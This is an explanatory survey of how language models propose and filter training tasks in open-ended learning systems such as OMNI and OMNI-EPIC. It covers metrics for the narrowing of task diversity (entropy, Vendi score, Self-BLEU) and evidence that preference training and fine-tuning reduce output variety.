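# Narrowing and homogenization of the tasks that language models choose for open-ended learning

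## How a language model chooses an agent's next tasks, and how narrowness is measured

Open-ended learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that keep finding new things to learn, with no fixed final goal. Typically, an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that solves mathematics problems, trains on one task after another, and the system itself supplies the tasks. In recent years, researchers have used large language models to write the tasks or to judge whether a proposed task is new enough to be worth the training time.

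When language models choose an agent's tasks, they draw on preferences acquired from human text, and several research groups have found that they return to a few familiar kinds of task. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Narrowing could usefully filter tasks and make an agent easier to oversee, but it could also stop the agent from learning and hide hazards from the people overseeing it. They disagree partly because "narrow" covers several conditions that need different measurements.

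### Why something has to choose

A simulated kitchen with a few dozen objects allows more tasks than any agent could attempt, such as picking up the knife, slicing the potato, or slicing the potato and then putting it in the sink. Most of these are useless for training at any given moment, because the agent has already mastered some and many others are so hard that it would never succeed and therefore never learn. A common remedy is to train the agent on tasks where its learning progress, the recent change in its success rate, is large.

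Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, point out that an agent that chooses tasks by learning progress alone can get stuck. It could rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations forever and make real progress on each one. Formulas that reward novelty directly can also fail, because an agent can satisfy them with a stream of trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a language model which tasks people would find worthwhile, reasoning that people write a great deal about what interests and bores them. OMNI is an early example of the loop described next.

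### Propose, judge, train, record

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models make nearly every decision. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with three task descriptions in plain English. To get a new task, it picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including some at which the agent failed. It then shows these to a language model, the proposer, and asks for the next task that is both learnable and interesting. The proposer's preference affects the choice most directly at this step. The embedding model has a less direct effect because it determines which old tasks count as similar. It turns each text into a list of numbers so that related texts lie close together.

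A language model next writes the program that turns the description into a simulated world, along with the reward on which the agent will train. If the program fails to run, the model tries up to five times to repair it. If it still fails, the system drops the task, so the agent never trains on tasks that the model cannot program. A language model acting as a novelty judge then compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.

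The agent then trains on the tasks that survive. Faldor and colleagues used a small simulated robot with six possible actions. It learned by trial and error, starting each new task with the skills it had learned on the most similar solved one. After training, a success check, also code written by a language model, tests whether the robot has done the task as described. In a study with 50 participants, human ratings agreed with that check 72.7% of the time, so the record of what the agent can do contains a fair number of errors. Solved tasks enter the archive. Unsolved tasks go back for revision, and those still unsolved after a set number of attempts enter the archive as failures. The loop then repeats with the larger archive.

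Each stage works only on what the previous stage let through, so biases can compound. Suppose 40% of a proposer's tasks are of one kind, and the judge accepts 80% of those but only 40% of the rest. That kind then makes up 57% of the tasks the agent trains on and 57% of the new examples in the archive, which guides the next proposals. The archive can also counteract this narrowing, because the judge is supposed to reject tasks that are too similar to those already in it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

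The model has a smaller role in systems where the designers fix the list of tasks in advance, since it only sorts that list. It has a larger role in self-play systems such as R-Zero, where training updates both the proposer and the solver (the model that attempts the tasks), so the proposer shifts toward proposing whatever earns it reward.

### A definition of open-endedness

Whether such a loop is "open-ended" depends on who is watching it, according to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. On their definition a system produces a sequence of outputs X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which could be tasks, trained agents or theorems. An observer studies the outputs up to time t and uses them to predict a later one, X_T. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer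 if and only if two conditions hold:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

This means that if an observer stops studying the outputs at any point, some later output will always be harder to predict, but seeing more of the past outputs improves the prediction of any given later one.

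Two imaginary televisions show why both conditions, novelty and learnability, are needed. The first shows uniform static. The observer soon learns the statistics of the static and has nothing new left to find, so the television fails the novelty condition. The second switches now and then to a random channel unrelated to the earlier ones. It keeps surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

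Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer's abilities as much as the system's. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs and a superintelligent alien would find none of them new, but a student of aerospace engineering would find them new and instructive. It also depends on the time span. The novelty of AdA, an agent trained on a very large space of simulated 3D games, begins to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of that length.

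Two details of this definition matter most for a dispute about narrow tasks. First, it has no separate term for "interesting", so what counts depends on the observer's error measure. An observer who tries to predict the wording of tasks will find paraphrases novel, while one who tries to predict the skills they require will not. Second, the definition does not guarantee coverage, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman Go by playing against itself. Researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of it and are simple enough for amateurs to learn, so years of surprising play had left an obvious gap. A system can thus be open-ended in the formal sense and still never visit whole regions of what it could learn, so breadth must be measured separately.

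### Four conditions that all get called narrow

Breadth is easiest to discuss in terms of task families, which are groups of tasks that share an underlying skill or structure, however they are worded. For example, a robot's simulator might support ten families, including obstacle courses, ball games, box pushing, and fetching objects.

The system may have missing families, so that box pushing, for instance, never comes up. It may reach all ten families but still be concentrated, with obstacle courses taking most of the training time. Its tasks may have shifted away from a human reference, favoring different families than people would, possibly with just as wide a spread. Or it may be recycling tasks, so that each batch looks varied but later batches repeat earlier ones in new words.

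All of these describe a single system. Narrowing, the concentration of one system's tasks in fewer families than it could reach, differs from homogenization, in which separate runs or different models converge on the same families. Suppose there are ten families, and each of ten runs puts 70% of its tasks in one family and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. If every run has a different favorite, each run is narrow, but their pooled tasks are spread evenly across all ten families. If every run favors obstacle courses, 70% of the pooled tasks are still obstacle courses. Running more copies, or mixing models from different companies, therefore makes the pooled tasks less concentrated only if the runs favor different families.

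### Measures that count families

If tasks are sorted into k families and pᵢ is the share of tasks in family i, the entropy of the shares is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Dividing H by its maximum, ln k, gives normalized entropy, which runs from 0 (everything in one family) to 1 (an even spread). The effective number of families, exp(H), is the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy. Friedman and Dieng (2022) explain in *The Vendi Score* that ecologists use this measure to count species. Total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, compares the shares with a reference distribution q. It equals the fraction of tasks that would have to move to another family for the two distributions to match.

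If 30 tasks are spread evenly over the ten families, each family has three, and the entropy is at its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30. If 21 of the tasks (70%) are obstacle courses and each of the other nine families has one, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 3.401, or about 1.27. The last row of the table adds a system that spreads its tasks evenly over four families and has none in the other six.

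| Spread of tasks | Families reached | Normalized entropy | Effective number | Total variation distance from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over ten | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 70% in one, the rest even | 10 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Even over four, none in six | 4 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.6 |

The systems in the two lower rows score nearly the same on all three measures, and the one missing six families even scores slightly better on two of them. Only coverage, the number of families reached, separates them. But coverage doesn't reflect how many tasks each family has, so one box-pushing task counts as much as a hundred. It also needs a large enough sample. A family that makes up one in thirty of a system's tasks has a 36% chance of being absent from thirty tasks drawn at random.

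Families can be counted in several reasonable ways. The effective number is one of what ecologists call the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. For the robot with the lopsided mix of tasks, the Hill numbers of order 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 3.6 and 2.

Entropy does not depend on which families are large. If people would put 70% of the tasks in ball games and the model puts 70% in obstacle courses, both distributions have a normalized entropy of 0.55, and only the total variation distance between them, 0.67, shows the shift. Real data show a similar pattern. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine language models the prior work behind published papers, asked for new research ideas, and sorted the results by seven kinds of method. Normalized entropy was 0.879 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (about 5.5 effective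 kinds) and 0.920 for the human papers (about 6.0). These spreads are similar, but the total variation distance was 0.211, so about a fifth of the model's ideas would have to change kind to match the human distribution.

A large distance from the human reference does not alone show homogenization, because nine models could each differ from it in a different direction. Testing for homogenization also requires checking which kinds of ideas each model produces more often than humans do. Chen and colleagues found that between 47.1% and 64.2% of each model's ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas, so the models had shifted in the same direction. These ideas were research proposals, not training tasks for an agent, but the same calculation can be applied to training tasks.

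Every number in this group depends on the list of families, and changing the list can undo the result. If the robot's 21 obstacle courses are split into seven families of three (ramps, gaps, moving platforms and so on), the same thirty tasks have a normalized entropy of 0.95. Whether a ramp and a gap demand different skills depends on the robot and can't be determined from entropy. The formulas also don't account for time, so a system that repeats last week's well-spread batch gets the same score again.

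### Measures that work from the text

Sorting tasks into families takes labor and judgment, so many researchers compute diversity directly from the task descriptions. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng, is an effective number that doesn't require families. The user supplies a similarity function that returns 1 for identical tasks and, usually, 0 for unrelated ones. For n tasks this gives an n × n table of similarities, K. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n add up to one and are roughly the relative sizes of the independent groups that the similarities form. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), which equals 1 when all the tasks are alike and n when no two have anything in common. It requires no reference set, so it doesn't measure a shift away from human choices. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers, which in their original form assume that the share of each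 species is known and ignore similarity between species.

The Vendi score's weak point is its similarity function. If the function returns 1 for two tasks in the same family and 0 otherwise, the lopsided robot gets a Vendi score of 3.6, the same as its effective number. If it instead returns 0.5 for any two different obstacle courses, perhaps because their descriptions mention different objects, the score for the same thirty tasks rises to 15.7.

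Self-BLEU is the measure most closely tied to wording. BLEU is a standard score for how many short runs of words a text shares with a set of reference texts. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed scoring each generated text against all the others and averaging the results, so a high Self-BLEU means repetitive output. The measure would rate "Push the red crate onto the platform" and "shove a blue box up to the ledge" as dissimilar because they share hardly any wording, though a robot would learn much the same from both. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes reports that Self-BLEU is weak at detecting mode collapse, a model's tendency to put most of its probability on a few typical outputs.

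The nearest-neighbor novelty rate measures how often a model writes new questions instead of recycling earlier ones. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) embed each new question and find the closest question from any earlier round. They count the new question as novel if the cosine distance between the two embeddings (a measure of the angle between them) exceeds a chosen threshold of 0.3. Because questions are compared only with those from earlier rounds, fifty copies of a new question in the same round would all count as novel.

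Dineen and colleagues also tracked these measures while training a proposer of mathematics problems for five rounds under R-Zero's rules. The Vendi score stopped changing almost immediately, and Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout, even though the proposer was, by their account, recycling similar questions. This may be partly because R-Zero already penalizes BLEU overlap within a batch, so the proposer had been trained against a measure closely related to Self-BLEU. When they used a method that kept the proposer more varied, Self-BLEU was roughly half that of the ordinary run, and the novelty rate was 1.5 to 2 times as high. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate could therefore be used to rank the two runs, but they did not reveal the stagnation within the ordinary run.

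*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on datasets that varied in one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the data were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. No measure responded to only one of these properties. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score ranked the datasets fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order, against 0.88 for the best measure. Without labels, however, a fall in the score could mean either that categories had vanished or that some had shrunk. Results also depended on the embedding model, and one built to capture writing style could not detect differences in topic. The study did not test descriptions of agents' tasks, where a small change in wording can alter the skill required.

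OMNI-EPIC's measures illustrate both problems in a working system. To estimate coverage, Faldor and colleagues flattened the task embeddings onto a two-dimensional grid and counted the occupied cells. How well those cells represent task families depends on the embedding and the flattening. To track progress, they counted the tasks that the system had created and solved and that a language model judged interesting when shown the archive of solved tasks. If that model has the same biases as the model that proposes tasks, the total can keep rising while the tasks stay within the same few families.

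## The view that language-model judgement narrows the search usefully

Zhang and colleagues would say that a system that ignores most of the tasks it could train on is working as intended. There are endless trivial variants of tasks, so an agent has to skip nearly all possible tasks, and its designers can only choose which ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of hand-written novelty formulas to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. People often sense that an activity will be useful much later, even if they can't say why. Children pick up skills by playing, and scientists explore areas with no known use. Two of OMNI's creators, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had already defended this kind of search in a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). If a language model has absorbed this human sense from text, researchers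 don't have to define it themselves.

On this view, language-model judgement is meant to narrow the search somewhat, and this could even increase coverage. For example, twenty ways to rearrange forks all belong to one task family, so an agent that tries only one of them still covers that family and has more time for others.

### From success rates to sampling weights

The first version of OMNI works on a fixed list of tasks and tests the agent on all of them at regular intervals. It corrects each success rate for luck. If random actions succeed at rate r and the agent at rate s, the corrected rate is (s − r)/(1 − r). It then updates two running averages. One, p_recent, moves a tenth of the way toward the latest corrected rate, and the other, p_gradual, moves a tenth of the way toward p_recent. Because p_gradual lags, a gap opens between the two whenever the agent's performance changes.

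OMNI adjusts both averages with the function f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)), which stretches differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones. Learning progress is |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where p_recent is the faster average and p_gradual the slower one. A task scores 0.179 if its slower average is 5% and its faster one 10%, but 0.007 if they are 85% and 90%. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a task that the agent is forgetting also gets a positive score. OMNI then subtracts the mean from the scores, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1.

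For Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, the judge was GPT-3, a model from 2020. The prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and lists the tasks the player does well. GPT-3 then labels each remaining task "true" if it is interesting and "false" if it is not. The prompt includes three worked examples. In one, the player can already collect wood, and "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" are labelled false, while every task with a different object is labelled true.

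OMNI builds the list of mastered tasks one at a time. It labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting, asks the language model which of the others are boring in comparison, and sets those aside. It then repeats this with the unlabeled task that has the highest success rate, until every task has a label. The model therefore only removes tasks that seem to add too little to those already on the interesting list, and never ranks tasks by how worthwhile they are.

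Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Here is the result for an invented list of three tasks, where the judge has labelled "collect 5 wood" boring.

| Task | Slower and faster averages | Learning progress | Share of training from learning progress alone | Share after the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 85%, 90% | 0.007 | 12.7% | 22.6% |
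| Collect 5 wood | 5%, 10% | 0.179 | 43.6% | 0.08% |
| Place table | 5%, 10% | 0.179 | 43.6% | 77.3% |

The effect grows with the number of variants. If "place table" and nine variants of collecting wood all had equal learning progress, selecting by learning progress alone would give the variants 90% of the training. With the judge's verdicts applied, their share would fall to 0.9%.

A task's learning progress can almost never outweigh the language model's judgement. Since the sigmoid's output never exceeds 1, a task labeled boring has a weight of at most 0.001. It could outweigh a task labeled interesting only if that task's learning progress were nearly seven standard deviations below the average. OMNI repeats the labeling as the agent improves, so a label can change, but the agent hardly trains on a task while it is mistakenly labeled boring.

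### What the judge added in Crafter

Zhang and colleagues treated 15 Crafter tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, which were placeholders they assumed the agent would always fail. They also removed the need to find food and fight monsters, but OMNI kept its lead in a shorter experiment that restored both.

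They compared OMNI with uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance, and with sampling by learning progress alone. The table gives medians over ten runs and includes two further environments described below. A task counts as learned when its success rate reaches 20%, or 60% in the kitchen environment.

| Tasks learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
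| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, no fixed list | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The second row is the best evidence for the filter. Subtracting the first row from it suggests that OMNI's agent learned roughly 68 of the 90 repeats, which it had hardly trained on, while the agent that kept training on them learned about 46. Once OMNI's agent had the skills behind the repeats, it needed little extra training to learn them. If each interesting task and its repeats count as one family, the judge also raised coverage from 9 learned families to 14.

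But Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and they made the boring ones by adding numbers. The examples in the prompt followed the same pattern. OMNI did about as well as an oracle, a hand-written rule that applied the researchers' own labels. This shows that GPT-3 could reproduce the labels, but not whether a model could find worthwhile tasks that its designers hadn't thought of.

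One of their controls suggests that this experiment needed very little judgement. They replaced GPT-3 with a rule that grouped task descriptions by their sentence embeddings and treated a task as boring if its group already contained a chosen one. When the only boring tasks were numerical repeats, such as "collect 7 wood" in a list that already has "collect wood", the rule performed as well as GPT-3, so removing them evidently doesn't take a sense of what people find worth doing.

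Zhang and colleagues added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", and labeled those boring too. With these tasks included, GPT-3 did better than the embedding rule, which tended to overrate the novelty of compounds because their descriptions are longer and look different. Recognizing a redundant compound requires considering what the agent can already do, and GPT-3 did this well enough to come close to the oracle. The judge therefore catches some repetition that a comparison of wording misses.

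OMNI did worse in a test with synonyms. GPT-3 labeled "gather wood" boring for an agent that could collect wood, as most people would, but this agent had no prior knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase separately. Of the tasks with a known success condition, OMNI learned 307, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress alone, while the oracle learned 389. Zhang and colleagues then added a note to the prompt explaining that the agent treated synonyms as completely different tasks, and OMNI's total rose to 393.

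The experimenters present this as a sign of flexibility, since a small change to the prompt fixed the problem. The problem also shows a weakness in using human interest as the filter, because a task that is dull for a person may still teach the agent something. The experimenters could write the correction because they knew what the agent lacked. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also revised their judgements after being given the agent's different success rates on synonyms, so a model with access to such data might need less help.

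None of these lists included a task that looked odd or pointless to people and later proved valuable, though the argument from children's play and scientific exploration depends on such tasks. A fair test would include some, let the judge label them, and then train agents on the rejected ones to see what the agents gained.

### Harder instructions, and tasks without a list

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball, then open a door". Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five instructions in a row, which gave 1,364 kinds of task, and used GPT-4 to judge which were interesting. OMNI learned eight tasks, compared with four for learning progress alone. Its average success rate across all the tasks was 0.75%, compared with 0.59%. The prompt again defined what counted as interesting, with worked examples that labelled recombinations of mastered instructions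 uninteresting. The result fits the view that filtering helps, but the agent mastered too few tasks to show what the filter would do over a long period of learning.

The kitchen experiment is closer to open-ended learning because it has no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 receives the tasks the agent does well and those it can't yet do, and proposes three more. It writes a sequence of conditions that a program can check for each new task, for example that the knife is visible and then that the agent has picked it up. In one case, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick up the apple, and GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine.

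OMNI learned 13 tasks against the baselines' 2, but the baselines were weak. They drew random sequences of up to ten conditions, which produced tasks such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most were far too hard, and a baseline of short random tasks would have been a stronger comparison. Zhang and colleagues also tested each method only on tasks it had sampled, so the two totals come from different lists. GPT-4 clearly proposed more learnable tasks than the random generator did, but the tasks were counted without being sorted into families, so the totals don't show whether its proposals covered a wide range.

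### Judging environments written in code

In OMNI-EPIC, where a language model also programs the simulated world, Faldor and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to propose tasks and showed it up to five solved and five failed tasks at a time. A proposal could therefore duplicate an archived task that wasn't in the prompt. To catch such duplicates, GPT-4o judged each proposal's novelty against the ten most similar archived tasks. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher who has an idea after reading a handful of papers and then checks the literature to see whether it is new.

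This second judgement sets a low bar. The prompt defines a task as interesting if it meets any one of five criteria: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, suitably challenging, or useful. In the main run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected only 1. Faldor and colleagues also counted the tasks that OMNI-EPIC created and solved, and the total was the same when they included only those that a model judged interesting. Most of the selection must therefore happen earlier, when the proposer chooses what to write.

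The designers did some of the selection themselves. They told the proposer in its prompt to avoid mazes and any task that involved grabbing or carrying objects, because the robot couldn't do that.

To test whether asking for interesting tasks increased variety, Faldor and colleagues removed the request from the proposer's prompt and skipped the second judgement. In another version they removed the archive. The full system spread its tasks over significantly more cells of their grid than either version. This supports the filter's defenders, since the request for interest broadened the search. But the comparison only covers two ways of prompting the same model, so it can't reveal task families that the model neglects under both.

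The evidence is also weaker than it first appears. These longer runs involved no training, and the system assumed that the robot had solved every task. One of the displayed tasks has the robot pick up construction debris and sort it into bins, which the published prompt rules out. Each method had three runs. If each run contributes one number, the exact version of the paper's statistical test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, even when all three runs of one method beat all three of the other. In shorter runs with real training, the differences in spread were not always significant, which Faldor and colleagues attribute to the length of the runs. The full system did clearly lead in the number of interesting tasks solved over five trained runs.

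The tasks differed greatly from the three that started the archive. They included kicking a ball past moving obstacles, pushing objects into containers, and crossing moving platforms. They also formed clusters, in one of which the robot always had to fetch something and bring it back. The setting within that cluster changed from an outdoor area to connected rooms to two floors joined by a ramp, and these changes may well demand different skills. Faldor and colleagues also list the number of objects and a time limit of three minutes instead of five among the interesting differences, but those look a lot like the numerical repeats that had counted as boring in Crafter.

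The two studies also treat combined tasks differently. Compound tasks were boring in Crafter, but OMNI-EPIC's showcase example of a stepping stone merges two bridges that the robot had already crossed into one with both gaps and moving segments. The difference is defensible, since dealing with gaps and moving segments together may be harder than dealing with each in turn, whereas collecting wood and then making a pickaxe may not be harder than doing each separately. Still, "interesting" has no settled meaning across the two studies, and whether a task is interesting depends on the agent's body and skills as much as on human taste.

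Smaller experiments suggest that interest is only half of a good filter. Faldor and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and compared single runs with the main run's 16 learned tasks:

- With examples drawn at random from the archive instead of by similarity, the robot learned 5 tasks.
- With no failed tasks among the examples, it learned 7, and the proposer kept returning to tasks like those the robot had already failed.
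- With a prompt that asked for novel, useful and entertaining tasks but no longer mentioned learnability, it learned none.

A drop from 16 to zero is hard to dismiss, even though single runs can mislead. Reusing old skills also helped. Over five repetitions, the robot succeeded at a median of 63.2% of tasks when it started from an earlier policy and 36.8% when it started from scratch.

Faldor and colleagues report that separate runs of OMNI-EPIC from the same starting tasks produced very different environments, which would count against homogenization, but they don't count how many families of environments the runs shared. They concede that the system may be recreating environments from its models' training data. They searched online and found no matches, and they expect that a growing archive could push the proposer beyond what people have already written, but their runs were too short to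 test that. OMNI-EPIC also discards rejected tasks without training on them, so no one can tell from its record which rejections were mistakes.

### Later systems

The models in both studies are now old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, GPT-4 from 2023, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o from 2024. A current model might handle the synonyms correctly on the first attempt, but it wouldn't fix the design of the experiments, because the experimenters would still supply Crafter's labels.

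Researchers have applied the assumption behind OMNI well beyond simulated robots. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a family of methods that use a model's "intrinsic notion of interestingness" to construct the next proposal. The family includes OMNI-EPIC and systems that design other AI agents, invent training objectives, and write scientific papers.

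*SENSEI* (2025) applies the idea to exploration. It uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to judge what is interesting in the agent's surroundings. To estimate how well the method would work without errors from those models, its developers wrote an oracle for a simulated robot's desk. The oracle counts a state as interesting if, for example, an object is moving or the drawer is open. Together, its rules cover essentially all the tasks already defined for that environment, so the standard for good judgement was, as in Crafter, a list that people had drawn up beforehand.

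Work from 2026 puts more weight on what the agent needs to learn next. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also has a model write environments as programs, but it contrasts its curriculum with OMNI-EPIC's focus on "isolated, interesting behaviors". *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) generates environments for navigation agents based on the policy the agent has learned so far, and *PlayTrain* (2026) trains agents on adaptable JavaScript games written by language models. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) returns to formal definitions of the kind Zhang and colleagues had hoped to make unnecessary, linking interest to how much better a learner will become at compressing what it observes.

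## The view that it brings open-ended learning to a halt

Other researchers fear that a language model choosing tasks will run out of new ones, however well it filters out trivial ones. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that a system drawing tasks from its own high-probability regions, without outside correction, tends to favor clean, familiar tasks like those in its pretraining text. It neglects rare tasks that demand more thought, such as those built on subtle metaphors or unusual logical paradoxes.

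Yu and colleagues make this claim about fields such as creative writing, where no program can check an answer or measure how hard a task is. In mathematics and coding, a checker provides some outside correction, but it only tests whether answers are right, not whether the problems are of a new kind.

### When the next task family becomes predictable

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness makes this worry more precise. If an observer records only the family of each task, and the proposer draws every task independently with each family's share fixed, then a task a thousand steps ahead is exactly as hard to predict as the next one. The novelty condition therefore fails, as it does for the television showing static. The system could produce a million more tasks, each worded differently, without being open-ended for this observer.

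Hughes and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models themselves. If a model has learned a fixed dataset, another observer could learn it too and would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. For people, this may take a long time. Someone reading Wikipedia in a sensible order would keep finding new material until they reached the limits of their memory, but they would soon run out if they read only about elliptic curve cryptography.

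They also point out a gap in this argument. A language model's output depends on its prompt, so a system that keeps changing the prompt isn't drawing from fixed shares. In principle, it could keep recombining ideas indefinitely if the results were checked against some external measure of validity. OMNI-EPIC changes its prompt each round by inserting archived tasks, so the definition doesn't imply that such a loop must halt.

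An agent might also keep improving at harder and harder obstacle courses after the families stop changing, and an observer who records only families would miss that improvement.

### The pretraining prior

A language model is pretrained on human text, so it starts out more likely to propose the kinds of task that people often write about, even when the prompt contains no examples.

Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 queries each without giving them any to start from. The diversity of the queries differed markedly between models, with Vendi scores of 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5, and lower scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to each model's pretraining. But all of these models were trained further before release, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

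### How raters' taste sharpens the prior

After pretraining, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces part of mode collapse to typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. Its central finding is that raters tend to favor answers that already had a high probability under the pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

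The effect on the model follows in a few steps. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y before preference training. The training raises a reward r(y), while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to p. The best solution is

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Now suppose that the raters' reward combines true quality, u(y), with a liking for familiar text of strength α, so that r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y). Substituting this gives

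q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β).

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels, so the new distribution is the old one raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. A stronger preference for familiar text or a weaker penalty increases the power.

For example, four task families might have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, with equally good tasks. If α equals β, the power is 2.

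| Family | Before | Squared | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle courses | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.68 |
| Ball games | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.25 |
| Box pushing | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.06 |
| Fetching objects | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The effective number of task families falls from 3.1 to 2.2, and the chance that 100 independent proposals include no fetching task rises from 0.6% to 50%. But no family disappears and their order stays the same, so rare tasks can still be reached under typicality bias, though it takes more proposals.

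Collecting more preference data wouldn't remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of what raters like would include their liking for the familiar. However, the raters were comparing answers to users' requests, so applying the formula to the tasks a model proposes assumes that the bias carries over to them.

### Archived tasks become examples

Repetition can narrow the tasks further. Yu and colleagues warn that a closed loop amplifies the formats of its first tasks, because the proposer extends whatever structure those tasks have.

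A crude model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an archive starts with one task from each of three families. In every round, the system picks an archived task at random and adds another from the same family. Although no family has an advantage, the largest one holds 61% of the archive on average in the long run, and which family is largest varies between runs. If the system favors one family even slightly, that family's share slowly approaches 100% in every run. Repetition alone is therefore enough to narrow each run, and a shared preference also makes the runs similar to each other.

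OMNI-EPIC asks its proposer for something new, so it shouldn't copy this exactly. Examples can also broaden what a model proposes. When Yu and colleagues prompted a model using a whole pool of 175 example tasks, its queries had a Vendi score of 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the pool itself. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because a set of 1,000 queries can reach a higher score than a set of 175 tasks. Yu and colleagues also compared finished sets rather than tracking how the spread changed from round to round, which is where amplification would appear. In self-play, Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of the proposer's collapse happened between the first and second rounds.

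### Where training reduces variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much diversity was lost at each training stage in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The usual sequence is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

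The Think models first learned from step-by-step solutions written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the result of Think's first stage and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the changes as percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

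| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Imitation caused the largest losses of variety, so typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. The study also doesn't directly test that bias, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs. The pretrained model was the most varied on average. Pretraining may determine which answers are most common, but later training accounts for most of the concentration on them.

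Reinforcement learning raised the Think models' diversity on most tasks, mainly in coding and summarization. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that these models' diversity had already reached its lowest point and that they had room to explore. The same stage reduced the Instruct models' diversity, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity. Some RL-Zero models became more varied than the pretrained model on tasks that matched their reward, but they were much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think.

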